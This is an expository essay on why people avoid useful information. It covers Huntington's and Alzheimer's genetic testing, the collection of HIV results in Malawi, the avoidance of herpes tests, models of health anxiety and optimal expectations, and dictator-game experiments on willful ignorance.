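Even their choices could be sensible if planning for an illness that never comes were much worse than failing to plan for one that does. Oster and colleagues calculate that it would have to be at least nine times as bad. As a rough check, they asked 300 members of the public whether, if they couldn't retire or have children at the ideal age, they would rather do it too early or too late. The answers split fairly evenly, which doesn't suggest a large imbalance, but the survey did not measure how strongly people felt, and its respondents were not from families with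 Huntington's. Even a large imbalance would explain only the choices, not why people with clear signs gave such low estimates of their risk. Procrastination doesn't explain those estimates either, because people can put off an appointment without changing what they believe.

### Gaining from optimism and paying for it later

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good things. Optimism makes the present more pleasant for them but leads to worse decisions, and they hold whatever beliefs give them the highest average well-being once both effects are counted. These beliefs are usually somewhat optimistic, because a small bias noticeably increases pleasure while the resulting mistakes do very little harm.

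Oster and colleagues add a test to this model. A person who takes it has to believe the result. If she declines, she can adopt any belief about her health, but she must then make plans that fit that belief. She need not choose the belief consciously, and might arrive at it by ignoring signs that contradict it.

Suppose someone has a 0.5 chance of carrying the gene and must plan either for health or for illness. With the right plan, a healthy life is worth 100 points to her and a life with the disease is worth 0. The wrong plan lowers either value by 50 points. For every point she expects to get later, she enjoys 0.6 points of anticipation now.

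| | Anticipation now | Average outcome later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, believes the true odds | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| No test, believes she is healthy | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Test | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Without a test, she plans for health and gets 100 points if she is right and −50 if she is wrong, an average of 25. The test would raise the average to 50, because she would always have the right plan. If she had to believe the true odds, she would take the test and gain 40 points. But if she declines it, she can believe she is healthy and get 60 points of pleasure from looking forward to the full 100. Compared with the average result of taking the test, she gives up 25 points later to gain 30 now.

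In this model, an at-risk person's anticipation is strictly proportional to what she expects, unlike the distress that led to refusal in the earlier model. She still refuses the test, because taking it would remove her freedom to believe something better than the evidence supports.

Her decision depends on how much anticipation matters to her. If she enjoyed only 0.4 points now for each point she expected, taking the test would give her 70 points and declining it 65. As her risk rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the test's advantage would grow from 5 points to 8, because a plan for health would be more likely to be a mistake. If the expense and trouble of testing were equivalent to losing 6 points, she would decline the test at 0.5 but take it at 0.8. This fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as signs appeared. Above 0.8, though, she would start planning for illness even without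 a test, and the test's advantage would shrink.

The model can also explain why people take the test when they already know the answer. Of the PHAROS participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30 per cent had taken it, and in another study 75 per cent of people who noticed symptoms while still untested went on to take it. They no longer had a hopeful belief to protect, and a positive result can serve as proof for a disability claim. Oster and colleagues have to add the value of this proof to the model as an extra assumption.

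The model fits people's beliefs less well. In the example, an untested person does best to believe she has no chance of carrying the gene, until her risk becomes very high. Real participants put their chance at 43 per cent on average. That is low enough for someone in the example to plan for health, but the model doesn't explain why she wouldn't settle on a lower figure, which would feel better.

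Some participants may not have noticed their symptoms, since the clinicians did not tell them what the examinations had found. Oster and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the rate at which known carriers notice their own symptoms, and participants still seemed too optimistic. Huntington's can also impair thinking, but people with few signs were slow to revise their estimates too, and there is no obvious reason confusion would consistently make people hopeful. A different model, in which people simply believe what they would like to be true, explains most of the same facts. The study is therefore better evidence that hope distorts beliefs than that these beliefs best balance present comfort against later mistakes.

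### Cost, insurance, family and the lack of a cure

When they enrolled in PHAROS, participants rated possible reasons for not having taken the test. Sixty per cent said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, compared with 20 per cent for the financial cost and 8 per cent for the time the test takes.

A bad result might also make insurance harder to get. Many Americans pay for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private. *Huntington's disease*, a primer for hospital doctors, reports that British insurers may ask for the result if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover. But insurance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Canada has national health care and disability cover, so people there risk less by getting a result, yet only about 7 per cent of Canadian participants took a predictive test, compared with 5 per cent of Americans. Insurance could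 still matter more than this comparison suggests, because the countries differ in other ways.

According to the same primer, people decline mainly because no treatment slows the disease. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, the lack of a treatment can make a free test worth little, but it cannot make its value negative. A test result also has uses besides guiding treatment. Among the 4,743 people in the British records whose reasons were noted, 71 per cent wanted to reduce uncertainty, 58 per cent wanted to plan for the future and 38 per cent wanted to inform relatives. The lack of a treatment probably matters because it leaves the benefits of testing small enough for fear or hope to outweigh them.

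A result can also reveal something about relatives who did not want to know. If a woman's paternal grandfather had the disease and she tests positive, her father almost certainly carries the gene too, so she might decline the test for his sake. At-risk participants in a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, feared stigma as well as information they could not take back.

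Planning a family is a strong reason to take the test, and 23 per cent of the people in the British records mentioned it. Some couples can now avoid passing on the faulty gene without learning whether the at-risk partner carries it. A clinic creates embryos by IVF, tests them, and transfers only those without the fault, but does not tell the couple whether any embryos had it. For these couples, declining the predictive test has fewer drawbacks, although they still have to go through IVF, which may be unnecessary.

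### After the result

Wiggins and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 Canadians for a year. Some learnt that their risk was higher, some that it was lower, and the rest had no new information because they declined the test or it gave no clear answer. People who received good news felt better. More surprisingly, after a year the people who received bad news were also less depressed and had greater well-being than those who were still uncertain. This weakens the case for declining a test on the grounds that bad news would cause lasting misery.

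The study was not a randomised trial, and people who go ahead with a test may be those best able to cope with it. They also had counselling. The study is good evidence that bad news need not be devastating for people who choose to hear it, but much weaker evidence about those who decline. Some of those who decline may overestimate how bad they would feel, while others may be right.

Later findings are broadly similar. Malcom reports in *Are You at Risk of a Genetic Disease?* that a group led by the genetic counsellor Wendy Uhlmann reviewed the testing guidelines and noted that patients generally have few adverse mental health outcomes after a test. The group recommends that clinics offer a psychological assessment beforehand but no longer require one unless a patient seems to be at high risk.

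Average questionnaire scores miss much of how people live with the knowledge of their genetic risk. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025) reviewed 22 publications, mostly on this subject. They describe people grieving in advance and constantly checking their bodies for symptoms, but also finding support and coming to accept the risk. A person can do all of these without scoring as depressed.

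Hensman Moss and colleagues include accounts by two people who tested positive. One had wanted the test from a young age and compared not knowing to a dark rain cloud. This person felt unsupported after the result, but later took it as a reason to travel and pursue other ambitions sooner. The other, a man of 39, waited until he and his partner wanted children. The result did not shock him, but he had probably thought more about his later years in the few months since the test than in his whole life before it. The test affected him partly by making him pay attention to a risk he already knew about, much as looking at an account does for an investor.

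### Alzheimer's disease

Genetic tests for Alzheimer's disease usually give a less definite answer than tests for Huntington's. The most important common gene is APOE. Its ε4 version raises a person's risk, but many people with ε4 never develop the disease and many without it do. Someone with a bad result can therefore still hope to avoid the disease, as with the less accurate test in the earlier medical example. Oster and colleagues similarly suggest that an imperfect test might be more attractive because it only partly limits what a person can go on believing.

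Even so, demand seems modest. When Roberts and others contacted people with a family history of Alzheimer's in the early 2000s, only about 25 per cent were interested in genetic testing. This figure is not directly comparable with those for Huntington's, because the researchers were recruiting for a trial, and some people may have been put off by taking part in research rather than by learning their result. An APOE result was also less useful for planning, because it could not show whether someone would develop the disease.

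*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 162 adults, each with a parent who had the disease, either to learn their APOE result or not. Over the following year, those who learnt it were not significantly more anxious or depressed on average than those who did not. Among those who learnt their result, people with ε4 were more distressed about the test than people without it.

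Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this study is stronger evidence about the effect of receiving a result than the Canadian study of Huntington's. However, it applies only to volunteers who were willing to learn their result. The overall average combines people who received good news with people who received bad news, so it can't show on its own that the bad news was harmless.

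### Treatments and testing in late 2026

A treatment that slowed Huntington's would give people a much stronger reason to take the test. In the worked example, suppose the treatment improved a carrier's life by 20 points, but only if she took the test in time. The total for taking the test would rise from 80 to 96, well above the 85 she gets from declining and believing she is healthy.

The most advanced candidate treatment for Huntington's is AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain in a single operation. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the American drug regulator agreed in November 2026 to review it and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. The evidence is promising but uncertain. After three years, the disease appeared to progress 75 per cent more slowly in treated patients, but the main comparison was with similar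 patients from a separate study, not a placebo group. According to BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington’s gene therapy*, financial analysts called the four-year results "weaker than expected". A larger trial with about 200 patients should begin screening by the end of 2026.

The prospect of treatment has not yet clearly changed how many people take the test. Hensman Moss and colleagues put the British rate at about 20 predictive tests per million people a year, nearly three times the average implied by the earlier registry figures. But they do not describe this as an increase, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Research may raise demand for testing before any treatment is approved, because most trials and many observational studies accept only people with a genetic diagnosis, and future trials are likely to recruit carriers who have no symptoms yet.

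## HIV and herpes tests whose results people could act on

A person at risk of Huntington's disease might decline the test partly because doctors can do little with the result. HIV and herpes results are more useful, because drugs can control both infections and people who know they are infected can protect their partners. If people still refuse these results, being unable to act on them is a less likely explanation.

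### Collecting HIV results in Malawi

In 2004, nurses went door to door in about 120 villages in rural Malawi, offering free HIV tests. Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, used this programme for an experiment on who would collect their results. Ninety-one per cent of those approached agreed to give a sample. Each then drew a token from a bag and received either nothing or a voucher worth up to three dollars, which paid out only after the holder had heard the results. The average amount was about a day's wage. Two to four months later, people could hear their results at tents that the researchers had placed at random, on average two kilometres from people's homes.

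Thirty-four per cent of the people who drew a zero went to the tent. Attendance was 43 percentage points higher among people with a voucher of any value. Even the smallest vouchers, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, roughly doubled attendance. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometres from their tent were about 4 points less likely to go than people who lived closer. A few tents stood more than nine kilometres from the nearest participants, and nobody came for several days, so the researchers moved those tents.

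Thornton concludes that psychological barriers, if they exist at all, are easy to overcome with small payments. The experiment shows that most people's reluctance was weak, but it can't show where the reluctance came from. Ten cents might bring in both a woman who wants her result but would lose an hour's work and one who would slightly rather not know. People may also use inconvenience as an excuse. Golman and colleagues point out that someone afraid of a test can blame its cost, even to herself.

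Some of the evidence suggests that inconvenience mattered more than fear. People who thought they might be infected had more reason to expect bad news, but they collected their results as often as people who thought they were uninfected. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid testing at home, which removes the return trip, increased take-up more than anything else. Thornton also notes that nearly 100 per cent of people stay to hear their results when a clinic offers a rapid test. But people who dread the result can refuse the test, so these figures don't rule out avoidance.

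Other findings are consistent with shame keeping some people away. Ten cents affected attendance more than distance did, which suggests that the money did more than pay people for the walk, and it may also have given them an excuse to go. Neighbours might suspect that anyone visiting the tent had reason to worry, but a person with a voucher could say she had come for the money. In the mostly Muslim district of Balaka, where women may be less free to travel, women attended less than men did, but only among people without vouchers.

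Two-thirds of people without a voucher stayed away, so avoidance can explain at most that share, and probably far less. A little over a fifth of voucher holders also stayed away, and they are the most likely to have strongly dreaded their results. Some of them may just have been busy, though, since the tents opened during the planting season in two of the three districts.

Asking people directly gives a much lower figure. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Among those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, and 23 per cent of those who didn't return said they were afraid of it. By their own account, fear kept away about 4 per cent of everyone tested. The true figure may be higher, because some people don't like to admit fear.

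### What people did with their results

About two months after the tents opened, interviewers who did not know who was infected visited participants in two of the districts. They gave each person about 30 cents and offered to sell them condoms at half the usual subsidised price. Thornton used only the differences in knowledge that the random vouchers and distances had created, because people who choose to collect their results may be more careful to begin with, and simply comparing them with people who didn't could mislead.

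Infected people who were sexually active bought an average of 1.7 more condoms if they had learnt their result. This comparison included only 52 infected people, so the estimate is imprecise. Uninfected people did not buy significantly more or fewer condoms after learning their result, and neither group became significantly less likely to have sex. The small effect among infected people may not be due to the result alone, because nurses also spent about half an hour counselling everyone who came.

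People in rural Malawi in 2004 could do little with an HIV test result besides decide whether to use condoms. Few could get HIV drugs, and an infected person no longer needs a condom to protect herself from the virus, so a positive result was useful mainly to her partners. Many people may have stayed at home because the information was worth little to them personally, not because they dreaded it.

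Among uninfected people, the results clearly changed beliefs. About half of those who hadn't collected their results thought they might be infected, compared with about 13 per cent of those who had. Among infected people, however, about half of those who had heard their result told the interviewer there was no chance they were infected, nearly the same proportion as among those who hadn't heard. Some who had heard were probably hiding their infection from a stranger, but others may not have accepted the result. If so, the assumption in the Huntington's research's model of optimistic beliefs that a person who takes a test has to believe the result is too strong.

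### Paying to avoid a herpes test

Not turning up is weak evidence of avoidance, because staying at home is also the easiest thing to do. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) made avoidance cost money. Their 194 participants, mostly students in California, read about the two types of herpes and then made a series of choices. In one, they could earn $11 by taking a type 1 test or $1 by skipping it. In another, the amounts were reversed. They were offered the same choices for type 2.

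Each participant had about a 1 in 10 chance of having to give blood and having one of her choices count. If she had chosen not to take a test, she would still give the same amount of blood, but the researchers would throw the sample away. Neither fear of needles nor the time involved therefore gave anyone a reason to pay to avoid the test. An independent laboratory would send the result directly to the participant, and the researchers would never see it. Someone who took $1 to skip the test showed that she would rather not have it even if it were free.

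The 5 per cent for herpes type 1 and 16 per cent for type 2 apparently come from the 96 participants who made these choices before a separate lottery experiment, so they represent only about 5 and 15 people. Among all 194 participants, 7 per cent paid to avoid the type 1 test and 12 per cent the type 2 test. Avoidance was therefore less than twice as likely for type 2 in the full sample, although the summary of *Fantasy and Dread* describes it as three times as likely.

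More people paid to be tested than paid to avoid testing. In the full sample, 23 per cent gave up $10 to get the type 1 test and 25 per cent to get the type 2 test. Most participants didn't pay either way, which shows only that they didn't care enough about the result to give up $10. Some of them might have turned down a free test, so the experiment probably misses milder cases of avoidance.

The final survey makes even the paid refusals harder to interpret. Of the 25 people who paid to avoid at least one test, 15 said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Some may have thought this was the respectable answer or misunderstood the choices, and others may have distrusted this test and preferred to see their own doctor. Of the 10 who said they would rather not know, 9 cited stress or anxiety, 5 worried that other people would find out, and 3 worried about insurers. The clearest cases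 of dread therefore make up about 5 per cent of the participants.

The comparison between the two types of herpes is more informative, because cost and inconvenience were the same for both tests. Participants put their chance of having type 2 at only 10 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent for type 1, but 93 per cent thought type 2 was worse. They paid to avoid the type 2 test more often, presumably because a positive result would be worse news. Ganguly and Tasoff also asked participants to choose between the two tests. Among the 21 people they classed as avoiders, 13 gave up $10 to take the type 1 test instead of the type 2 test, and only 3 gave up $10 to do the opposite.

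A third experiment, with 236 people online, did not show the same pattern. Participants imagined that they were at risk of an incurable hereditary disease and said when they would get tested for two forms of it. They feared one form much more, but avoided the two tests at similar rates, about 15 per cent for the more feared form and 16 per cent for the other. These answers were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than choices about real blood tests.

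### A model of health anxiety

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, offers a model that can explain why people might avoid the more serious test. A patient can learn her diagnosis for free. The diagnosis determines the best health she can hope for, and she loses some of that health if her treatment doesn't suit it. How she feels now depends on the health she expects to have later. In symbols, let s be the best health her diagnosis allows, let L be the average loss from choosing a treatment without knowing the diagnosis, and let u(h) be how good she feels when she expects health h. She avoids the doctor when

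E[u(s)] < u(E[s] − L)

where E means the average over the possible diagnoses. The left side is how she will feel on average if she finds out, and the right side is how she feels if she doesn't. If bad news would upset her more than equally good news would please her, finding out makes her feel worse on average. She refuses when this effect is larger than the benefit of better treatment.

Kőszegi shows that a patient may be less willing to seek a diagnosis when the problem is serious. Suppose the diagnosis is equally likely to raise or lower her expected health by x points. Let the benefit of better treatment be 0.2x and the emotional harm of finding out be x²/200.

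| Size of the news (x) | Benefit of better treatment | Emotional cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 16 | 32 |

When x is small, the patient goes to the doctor. When x is above 40, she stays away, because the emotional harm grows faster than the benefit. Kőszegi proves that small news almost never keeps a patient away if the diagnosis improves her treatment. The exceptions are patients at a point where their feelings change abruptly. In his example, a woman goes to the doctor with an inflammation but is too afraid to go with a lump in her breast.

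The model predicts that people won't avoid a diagnosis when every possible condition is perfectly treatable. A patient with diarrhoea might have food poisoning or a virus, but she expects to recover either way, so neither diagnosis is bad news. The model also predicts that anxiety won't stop people from taking precautions that tell them nothing about their health, such as washing their hands or using sunscreen. Even the most fearful patient will want a diagnosis if choosing a treatment without one would, on average, turn out no better than having the worst condition and treating it properly.

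Kőszegi also predicts that, if money is no consideration, an anxious patient will go to the best doctor available or to none. If her fear is weak enough for her to want some information, she will want the more accurate information a better doctor can give. Anxiety alone doesn't imply this result, which requires further mathematical conditions. In the earlier medical example, which makes different assumptions, some patients refused a perfect test but accepted a less accurate one.

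### Cancer worry and delayed visits

Research on cancer motivated Kőszegi, though he doesn't claim it proves his model. In two studies he cites, Lerman and colleagues offered genetic tests to people at high risk. Forty per cent declined a test for susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 per cent declined to learn their result for a type of colon cancer. The results were free, immediate and anonymous, so cost and inconvenience explain few of the refusals. Avoidance could account for most of them, although some people may not have cared enough to want the result.

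Patients also often wait before seeing a doctor about symptoms. A review of 12 studies found that 34 per cent of women with symptoms of breast cancer waited at least three months. The typical melanoma patient waited two months after noticing a suspicious mark. Some women said they were afraid or hoped the symptoms would go away. Others didn't think their symptoms were serious, so part of the delay wasn't avoidance.

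Two of the studies Kőszegi cites fit the prediction that the worse the news might be, the more people avoid it. In one, women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer than women whose symptoms were stable or improving. This is weaker support than it looks, because waiting longer also gives symptoms more time to get worse. In the other, women who had a relative with breast cancer waited longer than women who didn't. Delay can't cause a family history, so this is better evidence that fear was involved.

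*Sickness and preventive medical behavior* (2003) compares kinds of preventive care in two American data sets. People in poorer health were more likely to have flu shots and cholesterol checks but less likely to have mammograms, smear tests and prostate checks. This fits the model well. A flu shot reveals nothing about a patient's health, and high cholesterol is usually treatable, whereas a cancer screen might reveal something much worse. If sick people had fewer cancer screens only because they found it harder to get to a clinic, they should have had fewer flu shots too. However, doctors may recommend fewer cancer screens to very ill patients, who are less likely to live long enough to benefit.

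*Association of cancer worry and perceived risk with doctor avoidance* (2014) found that Americans aged 50 and over who worried more about cancer were more likely to report avoiding the doctor, while those who merely thought they were likely to get it were not. This suggests that how people feel about a risk can matter more than how large they think it is. But the survey didn't change anyone's level of worry, so it can't show that worry caused the avoidance.

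### Do people want to know when there is a treatment?

When asked about predictive tests for incurable diseases that appear later in life, people often said they would prefer not to know. Kőszegi's model can explain this reluctance and predicts that it would disappear if the diseases became perfectly treatable.

However, if people became keener on a test once a treatment existed, that alone wouldn't show that fear had kept them away before, because even an agent with no anxiety would be more willing to take a more useful test. Their reluctance to learn about an incurable disease is more suggestive of fear, but someone might decline such a test merely because it seems pointless. The answers were also hypothetical.

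Participants in Thornton's experiment actually chose whether to collect their HIV test results. About a third expected HIV drugs to become available to most people in their area within five years, and they were no more likely to collect their results than the other participants. This counts somewhat against the idea that treatment makes people want to know. But drugs that might arrive in five years gave them little reason to find out that week, and Thornton didn't randomly assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

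## People who choose not to see how their choice affects someone else

Willful ignorance means avoiding facts about how one's choice affects others. Someone in Malawi who never collected her HIV result may have preferred not to learn that she ought to protect her partners, or she may have dreaded being ill. Researchers can rarely tell willful ignorance from ordinary dread using health records, so economists study it in games where only a few dollars are at stake.

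### A game with a hidden payment

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to split money with a passive recipient. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a version with only two options. The dictator gets $6 from option A and $5 from option B. The recipient's payment depends on both the option chosen and a hidden state, and each state is equally likely.

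| | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the baseline condition, dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 74 per cent chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. In the hidden condition, they knew the two possible sets of payments but not which one applied, and could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of later research, that 44 per cent never clicked. When interests conflicted, 63 per cent of dictators in the hidden condition chose A, compared with 26 per cent in the baseline.

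Of the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 75 per cent chose B. All of those in the conflict state who hadn't clicked chose A. Their choice of A is weak evidence of selfishness, because a dictator who doesn't click expects the recipient to get $3 on average from either option. Choosing B would cost her $1 without helping the recipient on average, so A is sensible even if she is generous. The puzzle is why she didn't click.

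Suppose a dictator values each dollar the recipient gets as much as w dollars of her own. If she knows there is a conflict, A is worth 6 + w to her and B is worth 5 + 5w, so she chooses B when w is above 1/4. If she doesn't click, she chooses A, which is worth 6 + 3w on average. If she clicks and w is above 1/4, she chooses B when there is a conflict and A when there isn't, for an average of 5.5 + 5w. Clicking gains her 2w − 0.5, or 50 cents when w is 0.5. It benefits exactly those dictators who would choose B if they knew there was a conflict.

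Only a dictator with w below 1/4 has no reason to click, because she takes A whatever she learns. The baseline suggests that about 26 per cent of dictators are like her. At most about 26 per cent should therefore have stayed ignorant, and about 26 per cent should have chosen A when interests conflicted. The actual figures were 44 and 63 per cent. Some dictators seem to give when an experimenter tells them the facts but don't ask for the facts themselves, which neither a consistently generous nor a consistently selfish person would do.

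Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline gave mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. But the experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 16 dictators in each state of the hidden condition, so a few people could have changed them a lot.

### How well the result holds up

The design also left room for more ordinary explanations. Clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, and people often feel less guilty about harm from doing nothing than about harm from acting. Larson and Capra (2009) removed most of these differences in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, labelled "reveal" and "do not reveal", and opening either took the same time and effort. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

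Fifty-three per cent of dictators in the hidden condition opened the "do not reveal" folder. When interests conflicted, 78 per cent of them chose A, compared with 22 per cent in the baseline. The gap was larger than in the original experiment, but only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients. Of the dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60 per cent still took the $6, compared with 25 per cent in the original, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically clear.

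*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 6,531 participants, 33,603 decisions and 56 comparisons between conditions. Forty per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and giving was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants had to ask for the information than when experimenters supplied it. Two of the researchers write in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that the data came from 22 earlier studies. Fifty-five per cent of people made the generous choice when they were certain of its effects, and 39 per cent did when they had to ask.

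Assuming that everyone who doesn't look takes the larger payment, these figures allow a rough estimate of who stays ignorant. Out of 100 people, 60 look, of whom 39 give and 21 keep the money. Since 45 would keep the money if told, the other 24 must be among the 40 who don't look, alongside 16 who would have given. By this estimate, most people who stay ignorant would have been selfish anyway. Only the 16 who would have given behave in a way that Good's theorem can't explain.

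In 14 published studies that used the original game or something close to it, Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) stayed ignorant, though the rate in individual studies ran from 16 to 73 per cent. Researchers have also found no effect in some Norwegian samples, some donation experiments, and some games that involve trust. Grossman and Hua describe much of this variation as unexplained, and report that small changes in how experimenters word the question can have outsized effects in pilot studies.

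### What ignorance does for a person's self-image

The most developed explanation is that people stay ignorant to protect their opinion of themselves. Grossman and van der Weele modeled this idea in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013) and published a revised version as *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2017). The model is meant to solve the problem of how ignorance could excuse someone who knows she chose it.

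In the model, people differ in how altruistic they are, but nobody can observe her own altruism directly or remember her motives perfectly. She has to judge her character from what she did and what she knew at the time. Someone who helps gets

θW − c

where W is the benefit to others, θ is her altruism on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the cost to her. If she doesn't help, she gets 0. In either case she also gets μ times the altruism that an observer would infer from her conduct, where μ is how much she cares about her image. The observer here is the person herself, looking back. This last term is a kind of belief-based utility, but unlike a patient's belief about a gene, the belief is one she can change by behaving differently. A minority of people in the model care only about money.

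Someone can infer how altruistic she is from who else behaves the same way. The most altruistic people look, and help if help is needed. Moderately and slightly altruistic people don't look. Only people who care solely about money look, see that help is needed and refuse. Staying ignorant therefore hurts her self-image, but much less than knowingly refusing would, because some people who stay ignorant would have helped if they had known help was needed.

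To see how this can keep someone from looking, suppose a good image is worth 10 to her, the image of an ignorant person is worth 6, and the image of someone who knowingly refuses to help is worth 0. Helping costs 12, and the chance that anyone needs help is 0.5. The table compares three people who get different amounts of satisfaction from helping.

| Satisfaction from helping | If she learns that help is needed | Value of looking | Value of not looking |
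|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses and gets 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | Helps and gets 1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 | Helps and gets 6 | 8 | 6 |

The person in the middle row gets 10 + 3 − 12 = 1 if she helps and 0 if she refuses, so she would help if someone told her that help was needed. If she looks and nobody needs help, she gets 10. Looking is therefore worth 5.5 on average, less than the 6 she gets by not looking, so she avoids information that she knows could lead her to help.

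The image values in this example are illustrative, whereas Grossman and van der Weele derive theirs. In their model, the value of each image is the average altruism of the people who behave that way, so the images and the behaviour must be consistent with each other. They prove that such a pattern can exist if the chance that help is needed is high enough and looking is neither very burdensome nor very rewarding.

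### Testing the model

Five predictions follow from the model, and some are much better tests of it than others.

A selfish act should look worse if the person knew its effects than if she had avoided finding out. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, cite two experiments in which people did judge the knowing act more harshly. They add that someone making a choice may think less about appearances than an observer asked to judge it.

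The option of staying ignorant should also reduce giving overall, since the person in the middle row gives only when she can't avoid the facts. Giving fell by 15.6 points in the meta-analysis, which fits this. But giving would also fall if generous people were too lazy to click, so the fall is weak evidence that people stay ignorant to protect their image.

People who choose to look should be more generous than people whom experimenters inform, because altruistic people are more likely to look. In the meta-analysis, they were 7 percentage points more likely to give. The two researchers writing in Scientific American argue that this difference would not exist if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only reasons for ignorance. Confusion and laziness could produce it only if they were more common among selfish people. But indifference could produce it even if nobody were protecting a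 self-image. Selfish people have no use for the information, and if they don't look for that reason, the people who do look will be more generous than average.

Ignorance should be less appealing once people have made their choice. Grossman and van der Weele gave some dictators the chance to see the recipient's payment before choosing, and gave others that chance only after they had committed themselves. More people looked afterwards, although someone who cares only about outcomes has more reason to look beforehand, when she can still use what she learns. Indifference can't easily explain this result either, because an indifferent person would be no more interested in the recipient's payment after the decision than before it.

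Finally, the model predicts that some people will be willing to pay to stay ignorant. The person in the middle row would pay as much as 0.5. Grossman and van der Weele found that ignorance became more common as they raised the cost of information, which almost any theory would predict. But some people also stayed ignorant when doing so cost them money, and Cain and Dana independently found much the same. Like the participants who paid to avoid a herpes test, these people would refuse the information even if it were free. This behavior and people's looking afterwards are the best evidence for the model.

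One other finding fits the model less well. If the image values in the table stay fixed, looking becomes more attractive when help is less likely to be needed, because a person is then more likely to get a good image without giving anything up. If the chance that help is needed were 0.25 instead of 0.5, looking would be worth 7.75 to the person in the middle row, and she would look. But Grossman and Hua describe evidence that people find ignorance less morally troubling when a selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, which would seem to make them look less.

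### Ignorance when self-image is not at stake

Exley and Kessler tested how much of the ignorance comes from a concern with image. In six studies with 6,421 participants, mostly online, they compared the original game with one in which a stranger received the dictator's payment, so the participant chose between two other people's interests. She had nothing to gain by being selfish, and so no selfishness to hide from herself. If she wanted to seem fair, she could look and then choose the fairer option without losing any money.

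Between 62 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant in the original game, compared with 41 to 56 per cent in the version with two strangers. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image, which by this measure accounts for 14 to 34 per cent of the ignorance, depending on the study. The highest figure came from a study of students in a laboratory. The result held when the payments were ten times larger.

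Many earlier researchers estimated the role of image by subtracting the share of people who are selfish when told from the share who stay ignorant. In the same studies, that method attributes 40 to 56 per cent of the ignorance to image. It errs by counting every generous person who fails to click as protecting her image, even though she may not have been paying attention. It can also underestimate the role of image, because some people who would be selfish anyway may still prefer not to know.

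One of the six studies included two further versions of the game, with roughly 200 people in each condition.

| Version of the game | Share who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Participant's own payment and a stranger's | 65% |
| Two strangers' payments | 56% |
| Both payments go to the participant | 55% |
| Own payment and a stranger's, with a required choice about whether to look | 21% |

The most striking result is in the third row, where each participant received both amounts herself, so the information was worth money to her. Payments in this online version were a tenth of those in the original. Choosing A without looking would earn her 90 cents on average, while looking and then taking the better option would earn $1.05. More than half didn't look and gave up the extra 15 cents. They had nothing to feel guilty about, and all had answered questions to show that they understood the game.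 The most likely reason seems to be inattention or reluctance to go through another screen.

Even the estimate of 14 to 34 per cent may be too high. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of her own has no use for the information in the original game, since she will take the larger payment regardless. If she is choosing between two strangers, the same mild goodwill gives her a reason to look. She would therefore stay ignorant only in the original game, even if she cared nothing about her image. About a third of Exley and Kessler's participants were selfish when they knew the facts, so there could be enough people like her to affect the estimate.

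A dislike of hard choices explains a little more of the ignorance. Exley and Kessler changed the payments so that one option was always at least as good for both strangers, which meant nobody had to favour one over the other. The change also meant neither state was better than the other, so the information could not be bad news. Ignorance fell by 7 to 12 points, though the fall was statistically clear in only one of the two studies.

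### Changing the default

In the original game, a dictator who does nothing does not learn the hidden payment. Grossman (2014) compared this version with one in which dictators had to say whether they wanted to see it, and another in which they saw it unless they chose not to. According to Grossman and Hua, the share of dictators who stayed ignorant fell sharply at each step.

The last row of the table shows a similar result. When participants had to decide whether to look before they could choose A or B, the share who stayed ignorant fell from 65 to 21 per cent, about a third of the original rate. Larson and Capra also forced people to choose, using folders, and 53 per cent of their dictators still preferred ignorance, but their study was far smaller.

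Concern with image could explain some of this. Refusing information is harder to excuse than failing to click a button, so a person who wants to think well of herself might stay ignorant only when she can do so passively. Grossman and Hua favour this kind of explanation. They point out that people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer excuses selfishness, such as after they have made the decision, and inertia alone would have kept them from looking then too.

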